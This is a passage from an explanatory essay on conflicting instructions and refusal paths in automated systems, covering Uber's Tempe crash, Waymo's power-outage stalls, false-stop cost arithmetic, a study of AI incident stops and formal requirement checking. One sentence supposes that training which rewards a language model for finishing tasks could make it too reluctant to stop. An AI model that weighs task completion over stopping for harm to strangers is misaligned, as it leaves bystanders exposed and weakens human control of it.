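Uber capped automatic braking at 7 m/s², about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the brakes had reached this cap instantly at the start of those 1.2 seconds, the car would have hit her at about 17 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, which raises the estimate to about 35 mph. So removing the pause alone would have achieved little. The limits on braking and the slow recognition of the hazard also mattered.

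The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which was off because Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, avoided her in 17 variations, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so the results are probably optimistic, but they suggest that Volvo's system would have given the car a better way to refuse than it had that night.

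### When the instructions never meet

Volvo and Uber gave two reasons for switching off the factory system. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, so each system might have misread the other's signals. And nobody had designed the Volvo's brake module to assign priority if both systems sent it braking commands.

The second reason is that no single component has both instructions, so none can refuse the contradiction. This was the problem with the heater and the cooler, and with the controller and the collision-avoidance system at Überlingen. In the Volvo, both commands would have reached the brake module, but the module had no rule for which took precedence. Switching off one system prevented the conflict but also disabled the emergency braking.

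But designers decide where information goes, and they can run a wire, share a set point or add a supervising program that receives both instructions. In the Volvo, a rule such as "follow whichever command brakes harder" would have been short, although the car would then have braked for both systems' false alarms. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warning and emergency braking available while its own system was driving, and the NTSB found that this reduced the risk. The incompatibility was a real engineering problem in early 2018, but a solvable one, and Uber chose to test on public roads before anyone had solved it.

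A stricter version of this excuse is valid, because it may be impossible for any component to compare two instructions in time. Information can be out of date when it arrives, as happened with the slow program in the Amazon outage. The instructions may also belong to different organisations that have no agreement to share them. Designers can still limit the result. Knight Capital could have capped its total position without knowing about the old flag that caused the trades.

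### Leaving the decision to a person

Uber relied mainly on the operator in the driver's seat for protection in an emergency. There are good arguments for letting a person make the final decision. People notice things that sensors miss and can use judgement in situations that no designer foresaw. Uber's system was also still in development, so everyone expected it to make mistakes. A machine that works against its operator can also be deadly, as happened at Nagoya.

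A person can only make the final decision, however, with enough information, attention and time. The operator in Tempe had little of all three. The system gave no alert when the one-second pause began, although the pause existed partly so that she could take over. About six seconds before impact, she looked down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, and she didn't look up again until about one second before impact. She had looked down there 23 times in the three minutes before the crash.

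The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact. It also called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times in self-driving mode. It is hard to stay alert for something that almost never happens. The NTSB therefore listed Uber's poor supervision of its operators and its lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors.

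Keeping a person in charge does not require the machine to wait for that person, so this is the reason for leaving out a way to refuse that is most clearly a choice. The car could have started to brake immediately and let the operator cancel the braking, since any touch of the controls already disengaged the system. An operator might cancel a correct stop, but if the operator was distracted, the car would slow down by default instead of carrying on.

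### The price of a false stop

Uber said it used the one-second pause because it was concerned about false alarms, in which the car would brake or swerve violently for a hazard that did not exist. The concern was reasonable, because an unnecessary emergency stop can hurt people. Over the previous 18 months, test cars in self-driving mode had been in 37 crashes and incidents, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. This doesn't show that false alarms were to blame, since drivers run into the car ahead for many reasons.

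False stops also do harm over time, because people remove protections that interrupt them too often. Airbus did this when it silenced the A300's stabilizer alarm during automatic flight.

A short calculation shows when a stop is worth its cost. Suppose a system can either execute a command or stop. Let *p* be the probability that execution would be harmful, *L* the loss if it is, and *C* the cost of a false stop. Executing the command costs *pL* on average. Stopping costs (1 − *p*)*C* on average, because a stop is false only if the command was sound. Stopping is therefore the cheaper option when

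*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If a false stop is as bad as the harm itself, the system should stop only when harm is more likely than not. If the harm is 99 times worse than a false stop, the system should stop whenever the chance of harm is above 1%.

The difficult quantity is usually *p*, because harmful conflicts are rare. In an invented example, one command in 100,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 99% of the harmful commands but wrongly flags 0.1% of the sound ones. Among 10 million commands, 100 are harmful, and the detector flags 99 of them along with about 10,000 sound ones. Only about 1% of the flagged commands are therefore harmful, even though the detector seems excellent.

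Whether to stop on a flag then depends on the costs. Suppose that the loss from a harmful command is 100,000, in dollars or any other unit:

| For every 10 million commands | False stop costs 200 | False stop costs 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm needed to justify a stop | 0.2% | 4.8% |
| Probability that a flagged command is harmful | About 1% | About 1% |
| Loss prevented by 99 correct stops | 9.9 million | 9.9 million |
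| Cost of about 10,000 false stops | 2 million | 50 million |
| Should the system stop on a flag? | Yes | No |

Stopping breaks even when a false stop costs about 990. If a false stop costs 5,000, the designer could look for a cheaper way to stop, such as pausing for a few seconds instead of shutting down fully, or use a more selective detector. To justify stopping at that cost, the detector would have to flag fewer than 0.02% of sound commands, a fivefold improvement. Catching the last 1% of harmful commands would make almost no difference to the decision.

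The first column also helps explain why people disable protections that are worth having. Stopping saves nearly 8 million there, but about 99 of every 100 stops are false. Someone who works with the system every day will mostly experience the protection as a nuisance, and may never see the accident it prevents.

#### Where the rule can go wrong

This rule measures both harms in the same unit, which is uncomfortable when one is a delay and the other a death. It also assumes that a correct stop prevents the whole loss and does no harm itself. If every stop does harm *C*, correct or not, the threshold becomes *C*/*L*, which hardly changes the example (0.2% and 5%). If a stop prevents only part of the loss, *L* should be that part. The rule also needs a believable estimate of *p*, which may not exist for a conflict that has never happened before.

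It also leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence. Uber's pause was an attempt to do this, and checking again can rule out many false alarms. But a car at 43 mph covers about 19 metres in a second. Waiting is low-risk only if the harm doesn't get closer or larger in the meantime, as with a payment that a bank can hold overnight.

Concern about false alarms can't explain all of Uber's design. After the one-second pause for verification, the system still calculated that a collision was coming. A false alarm was presumably less likely by then, but the design ruled out hard braking at that point. The NTSB found that this increased the risk of testing on public roads. Uber later changed the design so that the car would brake as hard as the system allowed, even when braking could only make a collision less severe.

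Finally, the rule assumes that false stops and the harm from failing to stop affect the same people, or that whoever sets the threshold counts everyone's losses equally. A company that operates a machine notices each false stop, but the rare harm may happen to a stranger. If the company counts only its own losses, it will set the threshold too high. Training that rewards a language model for finishing its tasks could have the same effect.

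### When stopping is dangerous too

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had the opposite problem to Uber's. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for an answer.

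This is a refusal path, and it worked for most of the day. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. But Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that at about 5 p.m., far more requests than usual were arriving and answers began to take longer. Some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

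A queue like this can grow quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last will wait 15 minutes. One car that stops for a few seconds at a dark signal is harmless, but a power cut makes hundreds of cars send requests at about the same time. The stopping rule assumes that each stop does the same harm however many other cars have stopped, whereas here the harm from each stop rose with the number of others.

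In its filing, Waymo counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% of these ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo pointed out that the stops were not all at dark signals, since some came from ordinary congestion or the behaviour of other drivers, so the total overstates how often the refusal path was to blame. An account of a city hearing by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, puts the number of cars that people had to retrieve at 63 or more. (The same account has over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which must be the number of stops, as only 829 cars were there.)

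*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire unit on its way to a burning building, and firefighters had to move a third at the substation where the power cut began. One bus or tram waited 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Reports from the public and city staff peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, so ordering a fleet to stop doesn't mean that every car has reached a safe place.

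SFMTA cautioned that staff had kept these records for other purposes, that the effects of Waymo's cars were hard to separate from those of the power cut, and that most of the day's emergency calls were unrelated to driverless cars. It also thought that many incidents had gone unrecorded because staff were busy. The delayed ambulance is strong evidence that a stopped car can be dangerous, but the records don't show how much harm the stops did in total, or how much the cars would have done if they had driven on without confirmation.

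Such a car can stop in places other than the middle of an intersection, but a designer who considers only that case might conclude that it has no safe state and so should never refuse. Later in the day, Waymo instructed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said in The Independent's *Waymos blocked roads and caused chaos during San Francisco power outage* that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the problem an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and thought the company should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began.

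Some of the stopped cars were also blocking each other. According to a comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, this kind of jam may be hard to clear if the company treats each car as independent, because some cars have to move before others can. So the problem was also partly missing information. Each car's decision to wait was sensible on its own, but no car's software had information about the whole jam.

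An aircraft in flight is a much stronger example of a system with no safe state, yet pilots now decline a controller's instruction when it contradicts their collision-avoidance system. The lack of a safe state is a technical limit on stopping completely, but it is seldom a reason to obey two contradictory instructions.

Since the power cut, Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in confirmation requests, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer of them. Waymo said its updates would let cars cross dark intersections "more decisively". That should reduce false stops, but anything that makes a machine readier to proceed may also make it miss more real hazards. Waymo's cars have also missed real hazards. In November 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from freeways for repeatedly entering active construction zones, according to CBS News'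 *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Nothing connects those incidents to the changes made after the power cut, but they show that a company's cars can stop too often in one situation and too rarely in another, so making them more cautious or less cautious overall will not fix both problems.

A new California law could also make companies pay for some of the harm that a stopped car does to others. Starting in July 2028, it allows penalties when a driverless car blocks emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. In the stopping rule, this would move part of *C* from the patient in the ambulance to the company that sets the threshold. The law could backfire if companies respond by making their cars less likely to stop, instead of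 getting stopped cars out of the way faster.

### Nobody whose job it is to stop

People may also fail to use a stop that exists. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes the death of a man at a subway station near Boston in February 2026. He fell at the bottom of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside him. Everyone there was allowed to stop the escalator, but it was nobody's particular job. In 2012, Knight Capital's staff similarly could have disconnected a router but had no guidance on when to do it.

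In larger systems, it may be unclear who has the authority to order a shutdown. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* gives the example of a company that buys software with an AI agent inside it, where the decision might fall to either the vendor or the customer's head of IT.

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, tried to measure how often this kind of gap matters. He took 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near harms involving AI. Two language models from rival companies classified each case separately under rules he had fixed in advance, and he settled their disagreements by a set procedure. He excluded 187 cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

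For each case, he asked what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. A stop counted as available if somebody could have activated it with a switch or a legal power. If a stop was feasible but absent, he recorded whether the missing part was the technology or the legal or institutional authority to use existing technology.

| Outcome | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
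| Something stopped the system | 241 | 20% |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 | 28% |
| A stop was possible, but the authority was missing | 506 | 42% |
| A stop was possible, but the technology was missing | 126 | 10% |

Perez coded 632 incidents, or 52%, as having no usable stop. No stop occurred in roughly 80% of incidents, but one was available in more than a third of those. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* misreported the main result by giving the 80% figure as the share with no usable stop.

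Perez's claim that the missing element was mostly legal comes from those 632 cases, of which 506 (80%) lacked authority. The claim depends heavily on one coding rule. He classified deepfakes and similar content that spreads through online platforms as legal gaps because he judged that they mainly lacked a legal duty and a remedy that works across borders. He acknowledges that a reader who gives more weight to the difficulty of screening such content could call many of these cases technical. The two models also agreed on feasibility in only about 60% of cases before he resolved their differences, and he has no figure for how often they agreed on whether a gap was legal or technical.

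The result reverses for machines that act in the world. The missing element was legal in only 20% of the cases with physical harm, and in only 14% of those with systems that pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. This last group has just 35 cases, 23 of which involve vehicles or robots. Perez had not planned this breakdown, and autonomy was among the less reliably coded variables, so the breakdown is suggestive at best. But it is more relevant than the headline figure to somebody who designs a vehicle or an industrial controller.

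As Perez notes, the database is also biased, because a stop that prevents harm is seldom reported as an incident. The 80% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often AI systems in general fail to stop.

His idea of a stop is also broader than a refusal path. He counts the Tempe crash among the incidents in which somebody stopped the system, because Uber suspended its testing programme after the woman's death. This is hard to reconcile with his own rule that withdrawing a system after the harm is complete is not a stop, which he applies to a security robot that ran into a child at a shopping mall. More importantly, a company can be able to suspend a programme and still have a car that won't brake in time. The study is mainly about whether institutions can halt a harmful system, and includes little about whether a machine can decline a single instruction.

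Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle. This is a weak test, since it counts any stop that somebody could have built, but it does suggest caution about the word "technical". Perez codes a gap as technical when the technology did not exist at the time, which may be because it was very hard to build or because nobody paid for it. In the Tempe case, part of the technology needed was already in the car.

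Assigning authority costs much less than inventing a better sensor, so organisations that haven't done it have usually chosen not to. The strongest objection is that giving more people the power to stop a system leads to more false stops and more opportunities for sabotage. An escalator that halts suddenly can throw its riders, and Perez warns that anyone who can imitate an authorised person could take control of a system that accepts stop commands too readily. Few laws specify who may order a stop, but an organisation can name the people who may stop each of its systems and state what evidence obliges them to do so.

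## Finding contradictions before deployment

Imagine a school beside a chemical plant, with a motorised air vent. A fire engineer has given the controller the rule "open the vent when there is smoke inside", and an emergency planner has added "close the vent when there is toxic gas outside". Each rule is sensible on its own. Finding the contradiction before anyone switches the controller on takes four steps:

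1. List every source of instructions.
2. Write each instruction as a condition and a required action.
3. Search for conflict conditions, the situations in which the rules contradict each other.
4. Remove each conflict, or decide in advance how the system will respond to it.

It is easy to miss instructions in the first step. Besides the two rules, the vent may be controlled by an energy-saving schedule, the manufacturer's default settings, a cut-out that protects the motor, and a caretaker with a manual switch. If an instruction is missing from the list, later steps can't find its conflicts with the others.

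The second step exposes vague wording. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, rewrote 146 safety requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed. They used FRET, a NASA tool that accepts requirements in a restricted form of English, with places for a condition, a component, a time limit and a response. One rule, in effect, requires the robot to stop moving immediately if it loses track of the user. Another originally required corrective action "in a timely manner", which the team had to replace with a number, and they chose 30 seconds. FRET can't check whether 30 seconds is right, so they spent about ten hours over ten weeks talking with an expert on the robot. The 146 requirements shrank to 117, partly because different hazards had led to the same rule.

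The vent has only two conditions, so a table can cover the third step:

| Smoke inside? | Toxic gas outside? | Smoke rule requires | Gas rule requires | Permitted positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Nothing | Nothing | Open or closed |
| Yes | No | Open | Nothing | Open |
| No | Yes | Nothing | Closed | Closed |
| Yes | Yes | Open | Closed | None |

### Some situation or every situation

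Software can do this search, but it matters a great deal which check it runs. Let *s* mean that there is smoke inside, *g* that there is gas outside, and *v* that the vent is open. The two rules together are

*R*(*s*, *g*, *v*) = (*s* → *v*) ∧ (*g* → ¬*v*),

where → means "if … then", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". An ordinary consistency check tests whether

∃*s* ∃*g* ∃*v* *R*(*s*, *g*, *v*).

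In words, there is at least one situation, and at least one vent position in it, that satisfies both rules. The vent passes, since any of the first three rows will do. The check that a designer needs is

∀*s* ∀*g* ∃*v* *R*(*s*, *g*, *v*).

Researchers call a set of rules realizable if someone can build a system that follows it. For the vent, this means that every possible situation must have at least one vent position that satisfies both rules, and the fourth row has none. An ordinary consistency check treats the smoke, the gas and the vent position as if the designer could choose all three, but the controller chooses only the vent position.

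*Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (Gacek, Katis and colleagues, 2015) describes a classroom exercise in which six teams of graduate students wrote rules for the parts of a simplified microwave oven, then used a tool called AGREE to prove that the whole oven was safe. All six succeeded, but only one team had written rules that anyone could implement. Another team required the remaining cooking time to fall whenever the oven was cooking, and to stay the same whenever the keypad was enabled and nobody was pressing a button. An oven can't do both if it is cooking with the keypad enabled and no button pressed. These rules still passed the consistency check that AGREE had at the time. Proofs based on such rules were worthless, because contradictory premises can prove anything. The researchers also found faulty rules in two of their own large projects.

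Professional engineers make this mistake too. In *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System*, Backes, Cofer and colleagues (2015) examined rules for four cross-checking flight computers on a NASA aircraft model. One rule required a computer to set an actuator's command to 0 after registering that command as failed. Another required it to set the gain, a factor that multiplies the command, to 1 if its own data link had failed. The team wrote both rules as values of the gain, so they conflicted when both faults occurred. Neither the engineers who drafted the rules nor those who translated them into logic had noticed. AGREE, which by then had a realizability check, found the conflict and reported the combination of faults that caused it.

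A designer may want to exclude situations that can't happen. If *A*(*s*, *g*) is the designer's assumption about the world, the check becomes ∀*s* ∀*g* (*A*(*s*, *g*) → ∃*v* *R*(*s*, *g*, *v*)). The vent would pass if the designer assumed that smoke and gas never occur together. But that assumption needs evidence, and here it is probably false, because a fire at the plant could release gas and spread to the school. Multiplying the chance of smoke by the chance of gas, as if they were independent, would make the combination look much rarer than it is.

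Safety standards don't settle which check to use. According to *A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts* (2024), the car industry's standard ISO 26262 makes consistency mandatory for any set of requirements, but researchers have proposed many formal definitions of consistency. A buyer should therefore ask which check a supplier's "consistent" requirements passed.

#### Rules that last

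The table also has no column for time. Suppose the fire engineer wants the vent to stay open for at least ten minutes after smoke appears, and the planner wants it closed within two minutes of a gas alarm. Smoke appears at 12:00 and clears at 12:01, and gas arrives at 12:03. Smoke and gas are never present together, yet from 12:05 to 12:10 the vent must be both open and closed. The AWS outage was also a conflict of timing.

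For systems like this, Gacek and colleagues use the idea of a viable state. If *x* is the system's current state, *i* an input that the assumptions allow, and *G*(*x*, *i*, *x*′) means that the rules permit a move to state *x*′, then

Viable(*x*) = ∀*i* (*A*(*x*, *i*) → ∃*x*′ (*G*(*x*, *i*, *x*′) ∧ Viable(*x*′))).

A state is viable if, whatever input comes next, the rules permit a move to a viable state. Because the definition refers to itself, it applies at every later step and excludes any move that the rules permit now but that leads to a dead end later. The rules are realizable if they permit at least one viable starting state.

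### Why checking pairs is not enough

The obvious way to search a long list of rules is to compare them two at a time. *DesCert* (2022), a project on certifying software, defines what to look for as two or more rules that specify different values for the same output under overlapping conditions. Comparing pairs is enough for a single vent if every rule sets it either open or closed, because any conflict must include one rule of each sort.

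Pairs stop being enough when a rule leaves the system a choice. Suppose the school has a north vent and a south vent, and three rules:

- when there is smoke inside, open at least one vent;
- when there is gas on the north side, close the north vent;
- when there is gas on the south side, close the south vent.

Any two of these rules are compatible in every situation. With smoke inside and gas to the north, the controller opens the south vent; with smoke inside and gas to the south, it opens the north vent. With gas on both sides and no smoke rule, it closes both vents. But with smoke inside and gas on both sides, the three rules together leave no permitted action, and a reviewer who compared them only in pairs would miss the contradiction.

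The work of checking for conflicts grows quickly with the number of rules. A set of *n* rules has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 50 rules make 1,225 pairs. They also make 19,600 groups of three, and conflicts can involve even larger groups. Searching situations instead of groups of rules also becomes slow, because *k* yes-or-no conditions make 2^*k* combinations. A computer can check all 1,048,576 combinations of 20 conditions in moments, but at a million combinations a second, 50 conditions would take about 36 years.

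Some tools therefore deliberately check only pairs. *Incremental methods for checking real-time consistency* (2020) studies a check of this kind that needs less computation, and notes that passing it does not prove the whole set is consistent. The trade-off is reasonable as long as nobody takes the absence of conflicting pairs to mean that there are no conflicts at all.

### What solvers can do

A solver is a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, usually without trying them one by one. For example, if opening the vent is always permitted when there is no gas outside, a solver can dismiss half of those 1,048,576 combinations at once. To run the stronger check, an engineer has the solver search for a situation in which every possible action breaks a rule. The solver either returns such a situation, which then needs fixing, or proves that none exists, though the proof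 covers only the rules and assumptions entered.

Rules that extend over time are harder to check. Engineers often write them in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "at the next step" to ordinary logic. Theorists showed in the 1980s that checking LTL rules for ordinary consistency is PSPACE-complete, so the memory needed grows fairly modestly with the length of the rules, but every known method can take exponential time. Checking realizability is 2EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the time grows as an exponential of an exponential. A task that takes 2^(2^*n*) steps needs about 4 billion when *n* is 5 and about 18 quintillion when *n* is 6.

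These are worst cases, and real rules are often much easier to check. Backes and colleagues ran each of their main proofs about the flight computers on a laptop in under two minutes, although they had only 32 formal guarantees. Rules about quantities add a further difficulty, because Gacek and colleagues' method for checking them can run forever. Their faster version can report a conflict that isn't real, though they met no such case in practice.

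### Three established methods

Engineers in different fields have developed their own ways of finding the rules a solver needs and the conflicts between those rules.

#### Goal-conflict analysis

In the analysis that van Lamsweerde and colleagues worked on, analysts start from people's goals for the software and facts about the domain, then look for a boundary condition, the field's term for a conflict condition. For the vent it is ◇(*s* ∧ *g*), meaning that at some time there is both smoke inside and gas outside. Carvalho and colleagues describe three stages, in which analysts identify the conflicts, rank them by likelihood and severity, and then resolve them. Ranking helps because a large system may have more conflicts than anyone has time to repair.

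Much of the later research automates the first stage. Degiovanni, Molina and colleagues (2018) used a genetic algorithm, which randomly changes candidate formulas and keeps the most promising ones, and guided its search with a solver. Their method found conflicts that related methods could not generate, and handled sets of goals too large for those methods.

But an automated search can return too much, because one conflict has many possible descriptions. For the mine pump, which must run at high water and stop for methane, *Identifying Boundary Conditions with the Syntax and Semantic Information of Goals* (2022) gives the natural description, high water and methane together, and two others that also qualify. One of these is, roughly, that the pump stays off after high water now or runs after methane at some later time. A pump that does either has already broken a rule, so this description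 is little help to an engineer deciding what to prepare for. The method also can't find a conflict with a goal that nobody stated. If the school's planners never mention that the caretaker can open the vent by hand, no formula will include it.

#### Feature-interaction analysis

Telephone companies ran into the problem when they sold optional features. A customer might have call waiting, which signals a second call during a conversation, and call forwarding, which sends calls elsewhere when the line is busy. Each works well alone, but a second call triggers both, and the exchange can't both signal and forward the same call. To find such conflicts, engineers describe each feature and what it should guarantee. They check that each guarantee holds when the feature runs alone, then combine the features and check again.

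This suits systems assembled from separate products. The school might buy its smoke control from one firm and its air-quality control from another, and each product would pass its own tests. But somebody needs a description of both. In *Hybrid solutions to the feature interaction problem*, Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2003) assumed a market in which competing companies can't or won't share that information, and proposed a technique that works online instead. The large number of combinations is also a problem, because analysts have little evidence about which to try first. *Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild* argues that, despite years of progress on detection, researchers still know too little about which interactions occur in real systems.

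#### Hazard analysis with several controllers

Nancy Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from harm instead of rules. Leveson explains in the *STPA Handbook* that the method assumes accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components even when none has failed. Thomas (2020) sets out four steps in *STPA Introduction*. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent, diagram who or what controls each process, identify unsafe control actions, and work out how each might come about.

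For the school, the losses are deaths from smoke and from gas. The diagram has a fire panel, a gas controller and a caretaker, all with control over the vent. Analysts then consider four ways each controller's commands could be unsafe, which are listed in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare: a command is needed but missing, is unsafe to give, comes too early or too late, or stops too soon or lasts too long. "The gas controller closes the vent while there is smoke inside" is a command that is unsafe to give. "The fire panel keeps the vent open after gas has arrived" is one that lasts too long.

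In the last step, the analysts might find that the gas controller has no smoke sensor, so it closes the vent based on incomplete information. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* has a diagram of things that can go wrong in a control loop, including conflicting control actions and missing or wrong communication with another controller.

STPA is a good way to make the list in step one because it can include people and needs no formal rules. At Nagoya, a single STPA diagram would have shown the first officer and the autopilot each controlling part of the tail. But the method depends on the analysts' knowledge and patience. Three controllers with five commands each give 60 questions, before anyone considers combinations of circumstances, and answering them all doesn't prove that the analysis is complete. A team that has the resources for both should use STPA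 to find the controllers and their instructions, and a solver to search the combinations.

### What the checks found at Bosch

The best measurements come from Bosch, the German car-parts maker. *Formalization and Analysis of Real-Time Requirements* (Post and Hoenicke, 2012) covers 16 sets of requirements from Bosch car projects, each containing 9 to 81 requirements. Engineers had already reviewed them extensively. The researchers rewrote the requirements in restricted English and ran both an ordinary consistency check and a stronger timing check, which looks for any sequence of events that has obeyed every rule so far but can't continue without breaking one.

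The computer ran out of memory on two of the sets. The other 14 all passed the ordinary check, but seven failed the stronger one. So human review had apparently removed the plain inconsistencies but missed the timing conflicts in half of the sets the tool could analyse.

Post and Hoenicke give an example of two rules for infrared lamps that conflict only in some cases. If a test request is on, the lamps must come on within 10 seconds, but they must also stay off for at least 6 seconds. Both rules can be met if the request is brief. But if it lasts from second 4 to second 10, the lamps must be on by second 14, because the request was on at second 4, and off until second 16, because it was still on at second 10.

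Rewriting each requirement took two or three minutes, mostly to understand what the original meant, and the longest run of the tool took about an hour and a half. Repairs were harder, and some sets needed up to ten rounds because the tool kept finding another conflict after the researchers thought they had fixed the problem. In one set of only ten requirements, they deleted two, changed five and added seven.

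Langenfeld, Dietsch and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Analysis of Real-Time Requirements*, later applied a faster tool to the requirements for ten Bosch devices, with 26 to 701 per device. It reported timing conflicts in eight of the ten sets. People had manually reviewed these requirements several times too, yet the tool produced about 310 findings, 100 of which Bosch had classified as major by the time the researchers wrote. The tool took about four hours to analyze each of the three largest sets.

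The tool could miss a conflict among three timed rules, because it compared timed rules only in pairs, together with all the rules that had no timing. It reported no timing conflicts in the largest set, but that doesn't prove the set has none. Nearly 70% of the issues that the project raised, including typing mistakes and duplicates, led to a change in the requirements, and the rest led to a correction in the researchers' translation. The timing check can also flag rules that a controller could satisfy, because it counts dead ends that the controller could have avoided by acting earlier. An engineer may still want to know about those, since the rules don't require the controller to act promptly.

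### Using language models to find conflicts

The slow part of this work is turning ordinary prose into logic. A language model can instead check the prose directly for contradictions, but the results so far are mixed. *ConInstruct* (2025) tested models on instructions with deliberate conflicts. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had an average F1 score of 84.9%, against about 49% for random guessing. (F1 combines precision, the share of reported conflicts that are real, with recall, the share of real conflicts that are reported.) Smaller models missed more conflicts.

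Results on real documents are much worse. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) tested models on finding contradictions in ten privacy policies. Precision ranged from 9.1% to 26.3%, depending on the model and prompt, so even the best combination was wrong about nearly three of every four contradictions it reported. The researchers could not measure recall directly because they had no complete list of the true contradictions, but no single combination found all of them.

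Part of the gap is probably due to how rare conflicts are, which is also a problem for detectors of harmful commands. A random-guess score near 50% suggests that about half of the *ConInstruct* examples contained a conflict. But if only 5 of the 1,225 pairs among 50 rules conflict, a model that catches 80% of the conflicts and wrongly flags 5% of the other pairs will report 4 real conflicts and 61 false ones. *A transfer learning approach for automatic conflicts detection* (2025) points out that scarcity also makes models harder to train.

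False alarms do fairly little harm at this stage, because nothing has to stop. At three minutes each, an engineer can check those 65 reports in a little over three hours. Missed conflicts are the bigger worry, and the evidence on them is discouraging. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, on finding flaws in written requirements. The model missed many, its precision was poor, and the share of flaws it found varied between runs with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The test covered requirement quality in general, so the model might do better or worse on conflicts alone.

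Most tests of this kind are also too easy because they only cover conflicts between two requirements. In four of the data sets that *Towards Energy-aware Requirements Dependency Classification* (2026) uses, each requirement conflicts with exactly one other, and the model checks two requirements at a time. A model could get a perfect score on such a test and still miss the conflict between the three rules for the north and south vents.

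It is safer to have language software translate the prose into formal rules, which a solver then checks. *ARSENAL* (2014), an early tool for this, could introduce inconsistencies by mistranslating. A false conflict wastes some time, but a mistranslation can also hide a real conflict. Somebody who knows the system therefore has to read the formal version of each rule, as the robot-dressing team did.

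### Repairing the rules

Once a conflict is known, the best repair is often physical. The school could add a duct that draws clean air from far away, or a fan that pushes smoke out without letting outside air in. If that is too expensive, the designer can narrow one of the rules or write a new one for the fourth row of the table. The flight computers' engineers put their rules in order of precedence, so a failed actuator command sets the gain to 0 regardless of the data link's state.

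Any repair can create a new conflict, so the check has to be run again afterwards. Chakraborty and colleagues found that one of their robot's rules conflicted with two others. The first made the robot confirm an ambiguous or risky command immediately, while the other two required it to use more than one means of communication before confirming, for example when background noise drowned out speech. They rewrote the first rule and repeated the check, but did not report whether the conflict was gone. They had also checked each category of requirements separately, so they could have missed a conflict between a safety rule and a communication rule.

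The check also has to run again whenever somebody adds a rule or changes the equipment. This takes little work once the formal rules exist. In the later Bosch project, translating a new change usually took only minutes.

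## Deciding which instruction yields, and when to refuse

Some conflicts stay in the rules because removing them would take too much work or because nobody has found them. Most systems need both a precedence rule, to settle the conflicts its author anticipated, and a refusal path for the rest.

Suppose a company has two standing orders for its customer records. One is to delete every record older than 90 days, and the other is to keep records in open disputes for a year. The orders conflict when a disputed record is between 90 days and a year old. One night, the deletion program finds 12,000 records older than 90 days, and the orders conflict over 300 of them.

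### Five precedence rules

A designer could choose among at least five rules, and most of them could save or destroy the 300 records, depending on details that have little to do with the disputes:

| Which instruction prevails | What happens to the 300 disputed records |
|---|---|
| The one from the higher-ranked source | The company keeps them if its lawyers outrank its IT department |
| The most recent | The company keeps them if the order to keep them is newer |
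| The most restrictive | The company keeps them if "restrictive" means destroying less, but not if it means storing less personal data |
| The one with the most votes | The company loses them if two departments want deletion and one objects |
| Whichever a person chooses | The company keeps them at least until somebody answers |

#### Fixed rank

A fixed ranking is fast and predictable, and people can learn it before they need it. For this reason, pilots now follow their collision-avoidance system over a controller when the two conflict. Developers of language models also rank instructions by source. But a high-ranking source can be wrong or badly informed, and its instructions still take priority.

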